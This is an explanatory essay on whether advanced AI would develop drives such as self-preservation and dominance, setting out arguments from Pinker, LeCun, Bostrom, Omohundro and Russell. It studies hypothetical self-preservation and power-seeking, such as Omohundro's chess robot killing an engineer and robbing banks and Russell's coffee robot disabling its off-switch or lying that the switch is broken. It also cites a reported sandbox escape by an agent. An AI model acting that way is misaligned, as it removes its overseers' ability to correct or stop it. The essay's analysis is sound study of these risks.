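# Would superintelligent AI have evolved human drives such as dominance and self-preservation?

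## What evolved drives are, and how an AI system could come to have them

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Whether such a system would want to stay in existence or rule over people is one of the oldest disputes in the study of AI risk. Humans want to survive, and many want to dominate, because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. An AI system has no such ancestors and is instead produced by a developer's training runs, so the dispute is over whether it could still acquire similar drives.

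Whether AI would have human drives affects which dangers deserve the most worry. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. The familiar film plot in which a computer fights to stay switched on and ends up ruling its makers is a loss-of-control story that assumes the computer has human drives. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun rejected it in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that AI never went through natural selection, so it never needed a survival instinct, and they worry more about people turning AI into weapons than about a robot takeover. If they are right, that removes one route to disaster, but a system with no wish to survive can still do great harm by carrying out a badly worded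 order.

Some people who fear losing control of AI agree that machines have no survival instinct. Chin (2026) accepts this in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, but holds that a system with a goal, some tools and an awareness of its situation can act to protect itself without one. So the two sides may agree that the instinct is missing and still disagree about how much safer that makes AI.

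### How natural selection builds a drive

An evolved drive is a standing motivation, such as fear of death, that natural selection built into an animal because it aided survival or reproduction. Natural selection requires no planning. Animals of one species differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and those that lead to more surviving offspring become more common. Breeders can run the same process by choosing which animals reproduce. *The evolutionary origin of near-death experiences* describes an experiment in which Miyatake and colleagues bred red flour beetles for their ability to play dead. After ten generations, these beetles survived meetings with a jumping spider significantly more often than beetles that feigned death poorly, without having to understand what a spider was.

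Natural selection usually produces shortcuts. An animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness went along with poison in its ancestors' surroundings, and the reflex acts before the poison can. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses the term "vicarious selector" for an inner mechanism like this, which rejects a harmful action before it can kill the animal. Such mechanisms are older than brains. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022) points out that even bacteria, which have no nervous system and feel no fear, move towards useful things and away from harmful ones. LeDoux also distinguishes the circuits that produce defensive behaviour from the conscious experience of being afraid. The same distinction is useful for AI, because the danger comes from a system acting to protect itself, which it might do whether or not it felt anything.

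But selection favours survival only where it helps reproduction. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026) describes small marsupials in which all the males in a population die at eleven and a half months, at the end of their only mating season. They search for mates and copulate without eating or sleeping, while testosterone sets off a collapse in which their immune systems fail and their muscles break down. A male that put less effort into mating might live longer, but he would leave fewer young. An animal that inherits a drive to survive tries to stay alive without knowing that the drive evolved because it helped reproduction.

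### Dominance and the Hawk-Dove game

Dominance means priority over others won by force or threat. Biologists have studied it since 1922, when Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe published his boyhood records of which hens pecked which. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) sets out the modern definition, in which the same one of two animals keeps winning their repeated conflicts and the other yields by default instead of escalating. Dominance in this sense describes a relationship, so an animal on its own has none. High rank often brings food, mates and a longer life. *By Reverence, Not Fear* cites observations in which higher-ranking female baboons took in 30% more food than lower-ranking ones. High rank doesn't always bring such benefits, and Strauss and colleagues note that winning and keeping it can itself have drawbacks.

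Animals mostly don't fight all the time, even though high rank often benefits them, and the Hawk-Dove game is the standard way to explain why. This toy model grew out of a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price, although that paper simulated a different and larger set of strategies (Leimar and McNamara, 2023, *Game theory in biology*). In the game, two evenly matched animals compete for a prize. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove retreats from any attacker and shares the prize with another Dove. The payoffs represent reproductive success.

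Write V for the value of the prize and C for the cost of an injury. Two Hawks each win half the time and get hurt half the time, so each averages (V − C)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of V and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves average V/2 each. With a prize of 4, the payoffs are these:

| Encounter | Injury costs 6 | Injury costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk, against a Hawk | −1 | −18 |
| Hawk, against a Dove | 4 | 4 |
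| Dove, against a Hawk | 0 | 0 |
| Dove, against a Dove | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a share p of the population plays Hawk and animals meet at random. When an injury means a loss of 6, a Hawk averages −p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 5p, and a Dove averages 2 − 2p. While Hawks are rare, they do better than Doves and leave more offspring, so p rises. When nearly every animal is a Hawk, Doves do better, because a Dove gets 0 from meeting a Hawk, while a Hawk loses 1 on average. The population settles at p = 2/3, where the two averages are equal. When an injury means a loss of 40, the Hawk's average is 4 − 22p, and the balance drops to p = 1/10.

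When the harm from an injury (C) exceeds the value of the prize (V), the share of Hawks settles at V/C. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives the same formula. When the prize outweighs the injury, Hawks take over the whole population, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* entry explains. Selection can sustain fighting even when every animal would do better without it. With two thirds Hawks, each animal averages 2/3, compared with 2 in a population of Doves.

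Real contests are more complicated, since animals assess each other before they commit to a fight, but the stakes do seem to matter as they do in the model. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, because at most one can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps injure each other more severely in species where fewer females emerge in a fig. Leimar and McNamara conclude that dangerous fighting evolves where the loser would have little chance to reproduce later.

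None of these animals reasons about what to do. *Half a century of evolutionary games* (Li Richter and Lehtonen, 2023) repeats Maynard Smith's observation that game theory fits biology so well because its biological models need no "rational actor". The level of aggression in the model depends on two numbers, neither of which measures intelligence. This counts against the idea that a more intelligent machine must be more domineering. But it is only limited reassurance, because the same arithmetic would apply to a population of quite unintelligent programs if winning fights got them copied.

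### Self-preservation, power-seeking and dominance

People often conflate three behaviours when they argue about AI. Self-preservation is acting to avoid shutdown, replacement or alteration, whatever the cause. Power-seeking is acting to gain resources, influence or options that help with many goals. Dominance, as described above, requires force or threats, and someone who yields to them.

In animals, one of these drives can easily occur without the others. A fig wasp that fights to the death seeks priority over its rivals at the expense of its own survival. A squirrel burying nuts gains resources without threatening other animals. An animal can even have power over others without dominating them. Strauss and colleagues describe work on "leverage", which an animal has when it controls something others want and cannot take by force.

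In software, too, self-preservation, power-seeking and dominance can occur separately. A program that copies itself to another server before it is deleted preserves itself without dominating anyone. An agent that collects far more computing power than its task needs is seeking power, but it might still switch off on request. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the claim that agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power. If that claim is true, it has no bearing on whether such agents would care about rank. Evidence for one of these behaviours is not evidence for another, so a laboratory finding that an AI resists shutdown cannot by itself show that AI would want to be in charge.

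### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps it achieve another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses filing a tax return as an example of an instrumental goal. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file one, but most people do, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of things they care about. For most humans, survival is a final goal or part of one. Bostrom notes that designers could build an AI system that places no final value on its survival, and that such a system might still have an instrumental reason to survive.

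Bostrom also named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and an agent could have that skill even if its only aim were to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Bostrom argues that such an agent might not recognize its goal as pointless, even if it is, because recognizing that may take a different faculty from the one that makes plans succeed. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deep sense and still plan very well. Bostrom does allow exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be less intelligent might not stay intelligent for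 long.

According to the thesis, intelligence does not bring with it either a will to dominate or kindness. The thesis is only about what is possible, and the likely goals of an actual system depend on how people make it.

Heylighen objects that a language model acquires knowledge and values together, because it learns both from the same human texts. He adds that any intelligence needs values to select what is worth considering. For example, a chess game of 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each, can go in roughly 4 × 10^88 ways, too many for any computer to examine. His point about language models is a reasonable description of what training tends to produce. The chess example proves less, because although a chess program needs to judge which positions look promising, its only goal is to win at chess. A powerful planner could judge equally well what matters for some very odd goal.

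### How developers make current models

The systems at issue today are mostly large language models, which produce text and computer code a small piece at a time. A model starts as a neural network, in effect billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. The network learns grammar and facts this way, along with a good deal about how people argue, plead and bargain.

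After pretraining, a network can continue a document but has not been trained to help anyone, so the developer trains it to be an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the network's answers, and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the answers they liked. The result is a persona, the character that the model enacts. Heylighen argues that this training selects for the opposite of dominance, because the model scores well by pleasing the user, to the point of flattery.

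Developers then apply reinforcement learning to tasks such as mathematics and coding, rewarding mainly correct final answers. Chin reports that researchers at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, suspect this kind of reward may teach a model to get around obstacles, including some of its instructions. Finally, the model is used as an agent, with access to files, email and programming tools, to carry out jobs with many steps. An agent that controls the machine it runs on may be able to avoid shutdown, while a chatbot can do little beyond talking about it.

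Heylighen compares training to evolution because the algorithm tries something, keeps what scores well and repeats. But training keeps ways of answering, according to how well the answers score. An ordinary training run does not reward a network for surviving longer than other networks.

### Four routes to the same behaviour

Bostrom listed three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence would want: what its designers intended, what it inherited from any human mind it was copied from, and what would be useful for almost any goal. Each could also lead an AI to act as if it had human drives, and selection among AI systems is a fourth route.

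1. It works out that survival serves its goal. A system with a long calculation to finish cannot finish it once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep running even if it attaches no value to running as such.
2. Selection among AI systems favours the behaviour. If some systems leave more copies than others, whatever trait earns the copying will spread, as Hawks do. Humans may decide which systems to keep, as dog breeders do, or systems may copy themselves and compete without human control.
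3. It copies human behaviour from text. Stories and histories are full of people who cling to life and fight for rank, and a model that has learned to continue such writing may behave likewise when its own situation resembles the story. Bostrom was thinking of a digital copy of a human brain, for which text is a much looser substitute.
4. Designers put it in. The maker of a military drone may want it to evade attack, and a company may tell an agent to keep a service running whatever happens.

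The routes call for different remedies. Self-preservation that an agent has reasoned its way to should fade if shutdown no longer interferes with its goals. Imitated self-preservation might not, because it depends on how the situation looks and may appear even when no goal is at stake. The routes can also combine. A developer who tells an agent to defend itself against hackers has deliberately given it a little self-preservation, and the agent may find this just as useful when its operator tries to stop it.

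## The view that intelligence brings no drives of its own

None of these four routes starts from intelligence alone. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued for more than a decade against the common assumption that a clever enough machine would eventually want to be in charge. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his view, despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped certain testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, and an intelligent system need not have such circuits. He thought it telling that few technologists imagine AI developing "along female lines",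 fully able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate civilization.

Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that natural selection is a competitive process, so human reasoning comes "bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources", and people easily mistake the reasoning and the goals for a single thing. He makes a further version of the argument in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, which the computer scientist Aaronson published in 2022. Pinker's example is a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win but stupid for a team trying to lose on purpose. Because a strategy can only be called intelligent relative to a goal, he concludes that the goal must enter the system from outside.

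In the 2015 essay, Pinker underestimated how fast AI would improve. He called progress "hype-defyingly slow" and expected people to have plenty of time to correct faults. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) reviews his later forecasts. In 2022, for example, Pinker doubted that larger language models would stop making the elementary blunders of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that could fail to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do the sum. Alexander is right about the forecasts, but they concern ability. A model can get far better at arithmetic without acquiring drives, so Pinker's claim about motives needs a separate test. Given the failed forecasts, though, people can't count on having decades to notice if he is wrong.

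### The argument in five steps

Zador and LeCun made the same case in 2019, in a form that is easier to check. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. As premises and conclusions, the argument in Scientific American runs like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
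2. Animals try to survive because natural selection built that goal into their nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals to gain rank and reproduce, which is why people confuse it with a drive for dominance.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct.
4. AI systems therefore have no survival instinct, and no impulse to dominate that grows out of one.
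5. So AI can serve whatever goals people set for it, and it is unlikely to end up ruling them by accident.

Both sides of the debate accept the first premise. It is very close to the orthogonality thesis of Nick Bostrom, who is one of the people most worried about losing control of AI.

The move from step 3 to step 4 is weaker. A system may have an instinct it had no need to evolve, unless natural selection is the only way to get one. In the 2022 exchange, Aaronson gave a counterexample while arguing for a different point, that the idea of superintelligence makes sense. He imagined a computer that simulates Albert Einstein's brain neuron by neuron and runs it a thousand times faster. That machine would never have evolved, but it would presumably have whatever fears and ambitions Einstein had. Pinker replied, fairly, that current AI is not heading in that direction, but one possible case is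 enough to show that a system can have drives without having evolved.

Step 5 also overlooks that a system might do harm precisely because it serves the goal someone set. The AI researcher Stuart Russell pressed Zador and LeCun on this in 2019. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In it, an AI covers the land with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Pinker is sceptical of such stories, and one can share his doubts about this one. But the charge of projection, which works well against a film robot that craves power, doesn't apply here. The AI in this scenario kills people because they are in the way, not because it hates them or wants them to submit.

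Pinker also argues that a system that turned people into paperclips because it cared only about paperclips would be "artificially stupid", as quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* In the 2019 essay he adds that balancing conflicting goals is intelligence, and so is working out what a speaker meant. This fits poorly with his main argument, because if being smart doesn't imply wanting anything in particular, it doesn't imply wanting to spare people. A system could understand what its makers meant without having any goal that gives it a reason to act on that. Pinker's claim that sensible engineers would test a machine before giving it control of anything important is more convincing, but it is a claim about engineers and could be false even if he is right about intelligence.

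### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

Zador and LeCun support their argument with the behavior of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants, they write, live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance, although rival males sometimes fight over them. To Zador and LeCun, this suggests that dominance-seeking is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence". They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

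Male and female elephants presumably have about the same intelligence, yet by this account only the males fight for rank. If that is right, intelligence isn't enough to produce a drive for dominance, which is all that Zador and LeCun need for their first premise.

The same comparison cannot isolate the effect of testosterone, because male and female elephants differ in many ways besides their hormones. The article also gives another reason for the fighting: a male who loses may not get to mate. In the Hawk-Dove game, how much fighting evolves depends on stakes like these. The hormone may only be the means by which a male's body carries out a strategy that selection favoured for other reasons. Dominance also occurs among females, including hens, baboons and honeybee queens. Some females produce testosterone too, so these cases don't refute a link with the hormone, but they do make sex a poor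 stand-in for it. If what matters is whether winning brings an advantage, a machine's lack of testosterone is not much reassurance.

A claim about correlation also needs evidence from more species than elephants and orangutans. Researchers would have to score many species for intelligence, hormone levels, and how hard they compete for rank, then see whether competition goes with intelligence or with hormones. Scoring intelligence is feasible. Alexander points to work on primates by Reader, Hager and Laland, and to similar work by MacLean and colleagues that included birds. He reads these studies as evidence for a general factor of cognition, meaning that some species are smarter than others across a range of tasks. The remark about ambitious people is even weaker, because the smartest people are few by definition and so will be equally rare among those who seek power and those who avoid it.

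None of this evidence concerns self-preservation. A female elephant with no interest in rank can still run from danger. Testosterone can even work against survival, as it does in the small marsupials whose males die after a single mating season. In a Human Progress essay about HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in the film *2001*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes Pinker's joke that we already know of one advanced intelligence that evolved without becoming a ruthless conqueror, and "They're called women." Boudry admits in a note that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and will not let others tamper with their goals in life. The note matters more for AI safety than the joke does, because an AI that resisted shutdown and correction would be a serious problem even if it never wanted to rule anyone.

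### Two senses of "goal"

Even if goals come from outside, as Pinker argues, developers do give AI systems goals. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026) responds that these differ in kind from the goals of evolved creatures. In his account, an evolved creature has a bundle of drives that it cannot bargain away and carries from one situation to the next, along with a sense of self and a deep impulse to stay alive. A digital system has only a narrow target that applies in one context, with no self attached. He writes that a language model given no query will sit there until the end of time. Boudry objects that nearly all scenarios of AI domination assume software will have goals like those of evolved creatures.

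His HAL essay illustrates this with a chess program. The program has, in a loose sense, the goal of winning, and it cannot win if someone switches it off. But no chess program resists being switched off, even one move before checkmate.

The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chess program has no way to resist being switched off. It can only make moves on a board, and its model of the world includes no user and no switch. It would not resist even if its goal gave it a reason to. An agent that can read its operator's email and control the machine it runs on would be a fairer test. Boudry also says that developers should make every goal conditional, so that a system pursues it only while it is running and always subject to new instructions. That is good advice, but it protects people only if developers follow it and training produces the goal they intended.

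Boudry applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wing pattern fools a bird doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes benefit because moths that fool birds leave more offspring. A language model in use gets no such benefit, since deceiving a user does not help it spread. He therefore calls its lies the mere appearance of deception, much as a chatbot's declaration of love is the appearance of romance. This may be right about models in use. During training, however, an answer that misleads a human judge into approving it gets reinforced, so training can favor misleading answers even though no creature benefits from them. The victim of a lie also loses just as much money if the liar has no interests. Boudry accepts this practical point and considers role-play that works like deception reason enough to deny today's agents unrestricted use of people's email and bank accounts.

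Boudry and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also disagree about whether it makes sense to speak of an AI's drives. Séb Krier of Google had objected that the group assumes capable AI must arrive as a "unitary entity with drives of its own". The group replied that researchers inside the leading companies constantly describe models in terms of motivations because this helps them predict what the models will do. Boudry thinks this misses Krier's point, which was about whether any single system has goals coherent enough to make it one agent. The two sides could settle much of this by observation. If researchers can predict a model's behaviour in one staged situation by describing it as wanting something, but the same description fails in the next, Boudry is right to call current agents a "hot mess". If the description keeps working across unrelated tasks, whether the model has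 drives in the biologist's sense hardly matters for safety.

One reader of Boudry replied that the picture of idle software is already out of date. The reader estimated that agents could pursue a goal for about an hour, and that this period was doubling roughly every seven months. By the end of 2026, agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do this, an agent has to keep pursuing its target while files change and first attempts fail. Such persistence is part of what Boudry reserves for evolved creatures, but the agent may persist because someone assigned the target, and drop it once the job is done. Longer tasks show growing persistence within a job, not that an agent carries aims of its own from one job to another.

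### Software with no single self

Boudry takes part of his case from Eric Drexler. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) contrasts what evolution and AI development select for. Every animal alive today descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce, so every other ability that evolved depended on self-preservation. AI development selects for performance on tasks, both in training and when researchers choose among network designs, so a particular running system gains no selective advantage by lasting longer.

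Drexler also doubts that there is always a particular system to preserve. One application may call on dozens of models, each of which runs briefly for one task and then stops. Many copies of a model can pool what they learn, so the knowledge lasts even though no individual copy does. Similarly, when a researcher uses AI to design a better AI, tools are replaced during development and no single machine improves itself. Drexler would like people to organize powerful AI along these lines. Some models would draft competing plans, others would help people choose among them, others would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others would check the results. He grants that this arrangement would leave some failures unaddressed.

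A system made of short-lived parts can still pursue a lasting aim. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who borrows an idea from the science-fiction author Ted Chiang. She says that people who imagine an AI pursuing one goal whatever the consequences are really picturing a big corporation. Mitchell is criticising their fears, but her comparison also poses a problem for Drexler. A corporation has no body or single mind, and its employees come and go, yet it can defend its existence for a century because its files, contracts and standing orders pass from one generation of staff to the next. Software can do the same if each model reads a shared plan, carries out one step and updates the plan for its successor. The aim then outlasts every model, and if the plan includes keeping the service online, all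 of them will work towards that. Drexler himself warns about economic pressure on "AI/corporate entities".

### Bodies that can fall apart

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at Ikerbasque, the Basque Foundation for Science, asks what it takes to care about anything. He takes the enactive approach, which traces thinking back to the way living things maintain themselves. Quanta Magazine explains the approach with the example of a single cell. The chemical reactions inside a cell produce the cell's own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The cell must let in matter and energy to keep going, but it must keep most of the world out to remain a separate thing. If it fails to maintain this balance from moment to moment, it falls apart. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell, whether or not anyone has given it a goal.

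Di Paolo argues that an AI could care about surviving only if its parts depended on one another and on the outside world, with nothing guaranteeing that they would hold together. The shape of its body would not matter. He imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it practises them, but which may overheat when it does. Such a robot might ask its owner whether a job could wait until tomorrow. A language model does not meet this requirement, because the sentences it produces cannot damage its network.

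If Di Paolo is right, survival must be a creature's most basic concern, not a step towards some other goal. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realize it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and will adopt survival as a goal even if nobody asked it to.

Di Paolo makes a reasonable case that current models do not care whether they exist, but Hinton's argument requires only that an AI act to preserve itself. A commuter who depends on a car will lock and service it in order to get to work, even though the car is not part of anyone's metabolism. In principle, an agent could protect the server it runs on for the same sort of reason, and Di Paolo's account of living bodies cannot rule that out. Whether capable agents generally would do so is a further question. Mitchell thinks not,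 because a person sent for a cup of coffee does not start by gathering all the world's resources.

Harm may not require even that much. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that systems let loose with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". Another reader of Boudry said that an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. If so, lacking a precarious body did not stop the agent from doing harm. The reader thought this required no malice, only great competence at following a path.

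### The routes that remain open

Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that no drive follows from intelligence alone. Drexler and Boudry agree, but they also describe other ways an AI could come to protect itself. In a note to his essay, Drexler lists reinforcement learning in which a system interacts with its surroundings, imitation of human behaviour, designs that keep a goal in place over time, and economic pressure. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that developers and governments can change. Boudry compares current AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, but he grants that systems copying themselves in the wild could acquire a real survival drive after millions of rounds of selection, and he supports a ban on releasing such systems. In his essay for Human Progress, Pinker makes the same concession about AIs that had to compete in a Darwinian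 contest without human supervision.

But drives that are contingent can still be common. Developers already routinely train language models by reinforcement learning and imitation of human writing, which are two of the conditions on Drexler's list. A company that sells an agent for long jobs has a commercial reason to add a third by making the agent hold on to its goals.

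## The view that almost any goal gives a reason to survive and gain power

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Its supporters agree with Pinker that intelligence does not in itself create a wish to live, but they think a capable planner would protect itself anyway, as a means to whatever goal it had.

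### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He used "drive" for any tendency that a system will have "unless explicitly counteracted". This definition doesn't require feelings. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge like those people feel and sometimes resist.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot would win no more games if someone unplugged it, so it would rank that future very low and look for ways to prevent it. If it expected an engineer to keep trying, killing the engineer would become an attractive plan, because a goal that covers only chess gives it no reason to avoid murder. The robot could also use more computing power and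 money for chess books and tutors, and it might rob banks and break into computers to get them. It would store copies of its data in several places. It would even resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro compares the robot to a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

He includes domination among the ways such a system might take resources from others, along with trade, manipulation and theft. The robot has no goal of gaining rank, and it would trade if that led to more chess. So the argument directly predicts self-preservation and power-seeking, but it predicts dominance only where force or threats are the best way to get something.

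Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses economics to explain why an AI would pursue a goal single-mindedly. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could travel in circles forever, spending time and energy without ending up better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can rule out losses of this kind only by acting as if it maximized expected utility. This means acting as if it gave every outcome a score, weighted the scores by probability, and chose the action with the highest average. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them, whether it started as a neural network or a theorem prover.

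Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of removing them. If he is right, a system could become very capable and still have aims that partly conflict, and the chess robot would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that an AI whose goal is to play chess has a reason to protect itself, because "being turned off means that you play no chess". He applies the same logic to companies, insect hives and bacteria. He allows exceptions for goals he calls "perverse", such as turning oneself off. He also says he has seen no evidence that giving AI good goals is extremely hard.

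### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom's 2012 version is more cautious. He looks for things that would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, and concludes that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists five and discusses when each would matter less.

| Instrumental goal | Why it serves most final goals | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards a goal that lies in the future | A copy with the same goal can do the work |
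| Keeping its final goals unchanged | A later self with other goals would stop pursuing the present ones | Others may only make deals with an agent that adopts a goal of keeping its word |
| Better reasoning | Good predictions and plans make success more likely | The agent can rely on expert advice |
| Better technology | The agent gets more of what it values from the same inputs | Development costs more than it brings in |
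| More resources | Matter, energy and computing power help with almost any project | Rivals already hold them |

Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of an animal with little further need of intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

He also thinks that for a software agent, keeping a goal can matter more than keeping a particular body or program. An agent that can make exact copies of itself has little reason to protect any one of them. So an AI that lets someone delete one copy might still resist a change to its goals.

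The most extreme behaviour this view predicts is endless expansion to gather resources. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that has no rivals and can build self-reproducing space probes. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use material from distant stars to build defences and extra computers. Launching one successful probe would take so few resources that expansion could be worthwhile for even a very small benefit. But he adds that agents without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may find that gathering more resources isn't worth the effort. A reason to expand endlessly therefore depends on several conditions that a reason to avoid shutdown does not require.

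Hinton told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set subgoals will adopt survival as one. Bostrom makes the weaker claim that many agents are likely to do so. The magazine also reports that Hinton, in a 2025 lecture, concluded from a test of a chatbot that "They want to survive like we do." Instrumental convergence does not support that comparison, because it explains survival only as a means to other goals, and people with no unfinished projects can still be terrified of dying.

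### The coffee robot, step by step

Russell used the example of a robot that fetches coffee instead of one that plays chess. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he wrote that a machine's drive to preserve itself is a logical consequence of having a purpose, rather than something innate or something people put there.

In 2019 he restated this as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices made in stages. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Solving the model means finding the rule for choosing actions that earns the highest total reward on average.

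Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for everything else. A human nearby may switch it off on the way, and the robot can disable the switch before it sets out. (In Russell's own version, it presses a button that "switches off" the human.)

1. If the robot leaves the switch alone, there is a 1% chance that the human uses it. The average reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.
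2. If the robot disables the switch first, it always delivers the coffee, so the reward is 1.
3. Since 1 is more than 0.99, the best rule is to disable the switch.

The result holds even if the chance of shutdown is one in a million, because leaving the switch alone then earns 0.999999 on average, which is still less than 1. Russell stressed how little the example requires: "No hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions".

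The argument assumes that disabling the switch doesn't reduce the robot's reward. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty, c, whenever the robot disables the switch. Doing so then earns 1 − c, so the robot does it only if c is below 0.01. A delay can have the same effect. If tampering with the switch makes the coffee late, and late coffee is worth only 0.98, the robot will leave the switch alone.

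More generally, the penalty has to exceed the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the job. A penalty of 0.02 is enough for the coffee robot, but it is too small if the chance of shutdown rises to 30%, or if the job is worth 100 instead of 1. A designer who sets the penalty while testing the robot on small errands may set it too low for an important one.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, generalizes this calculation. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Acting is worth U, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth pU if the human lets the robot go ahead with a fixed probability p. Setting p to 0.99 and U to 1 gives the coffee robot's numbers. The robot does best to act at once when U is positive and to switch itself off when U is negative, so waiting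 is never better than both other options.

This result depends on the robot treating the human as a random hazard, like lightning. A person who reaches for the switch may have noticed that the coffee is scalding or that a child is in the way, but the robot doesn't treat the attempt as evidence that it should stop. Russell proposes to fix this by making the robot uncertain about what people want.

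### What LeCun and Zador objected to

Russell gave the coffee example in a Facebook discussion of Zador and LeCun's article in Scientific American. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, then asked LeCun to respond. Ben Pace compiled a transcript of the thread, titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

LeCun first replied that the robot has no more motive to preserve itself once it has brought the coffee, so you can then turn it off. This is correct in the model, where no reward remains after delivery, but by then the robot has already disabled the switch. Some goals also have no natural end. Elliot Olds, whose comment had prompted Russell's example, mentioned an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

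An agent with a limited task can still have a reason to keep running after finishing it. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again, check their quality, and gather more resources for further checks, as long as it had no better use for its time. If a coffee robot was 99.9% sure it had delivered the coffee, staying on to check could raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is a very weak reason to resist shutdown, and a small penalty would outweigh it. LeCun is right that finishing the task removes most of the motive to resist.

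He also said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, which would be like building a car without brakes. The penalty c is a simple safeguard term, and it works when it is large enough and covers the right action. But a penalty for disabling the switch doesn't stop the robot from locking the office door or telling the human that the switch is broken. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats for designers to add them all, and that businesses have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Omohundro had argued in his 2008 talk that a system whose goal favours some action will look for ways around a ban on it, perhaps by building another agent to do it.

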